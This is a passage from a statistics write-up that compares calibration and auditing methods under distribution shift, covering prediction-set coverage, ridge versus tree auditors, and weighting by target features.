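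The remaining simulation, which has no shift, compares the method with plain quantile regression, the basis of BatchGCP, as the number of groups grows relative to the amount of data. The outcome is a weighted sum of d normally distributed features plus noise. For each feature, the class contains an indicator for people with a positive value, so each threshold function has d + 1 parameters. Both methods estimate a lower limit at the 5% quantile and an upper limit at the 95% quantile. Gibbs and colleagues repeated the comparison for 100 calibration samples at each sample size.

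Plain quantile regression could cover far less than 90% of new outcomes, even in samples many analysts would call large, because it overfits the calibration records. The randomised version of Gibbs and colleagues' method covered exactly 90% at every sample size, and the unrandomised version covered slightly more.

### Where the designs agree

Ridge regression was a better auditor than trees in the polling experiment and the first two treatment simulations, but a worse one in Ye and Li's simulations. The error formula for shifts outside the class explains how both results are possible. The error is an average product of the unaudited part of the density ratio and the predictor's remaining mistakes, so an auditor can succeed by representing either one. In the treatment simulations, the true effects were linear. Forests tend to predict values that are too moderate at the extremes, and a linear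 correction can undo much of that whatever the shift. In Ye and Li's simulations, the linear model's mistakes and the targets were both curved, so a linear auditor could represent neither. The polling experiment varied the form of the shift but kept the voting data the same, so it gives the cleanest evidence that the form of the ratio matters too.

In each design, a richer class also requires more data. Prediction sets from plain quantile regression had too little coverage when there were too many groups, and tree audits on 500 records made treatment estimates worse in populations that had not shifted. For prediction sets, Gibbs and colleagues' method restores average coverage exactly. Averages and treatment effects have no equivalent adjustment, so the analyst has to choose a smaller class, stop the algorithm early or collect more audit records.

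Methods that used the target's features had no consistent advantage. They did best when the shift was moderate and the source was large. Under strong shifts, their estimates depended on a few people with very large weights, and a predictor corrected without any target data was sometimes more accurate. But in most of the treatment simulations, the corrected predictors' errors also grew as the shift got stronger.
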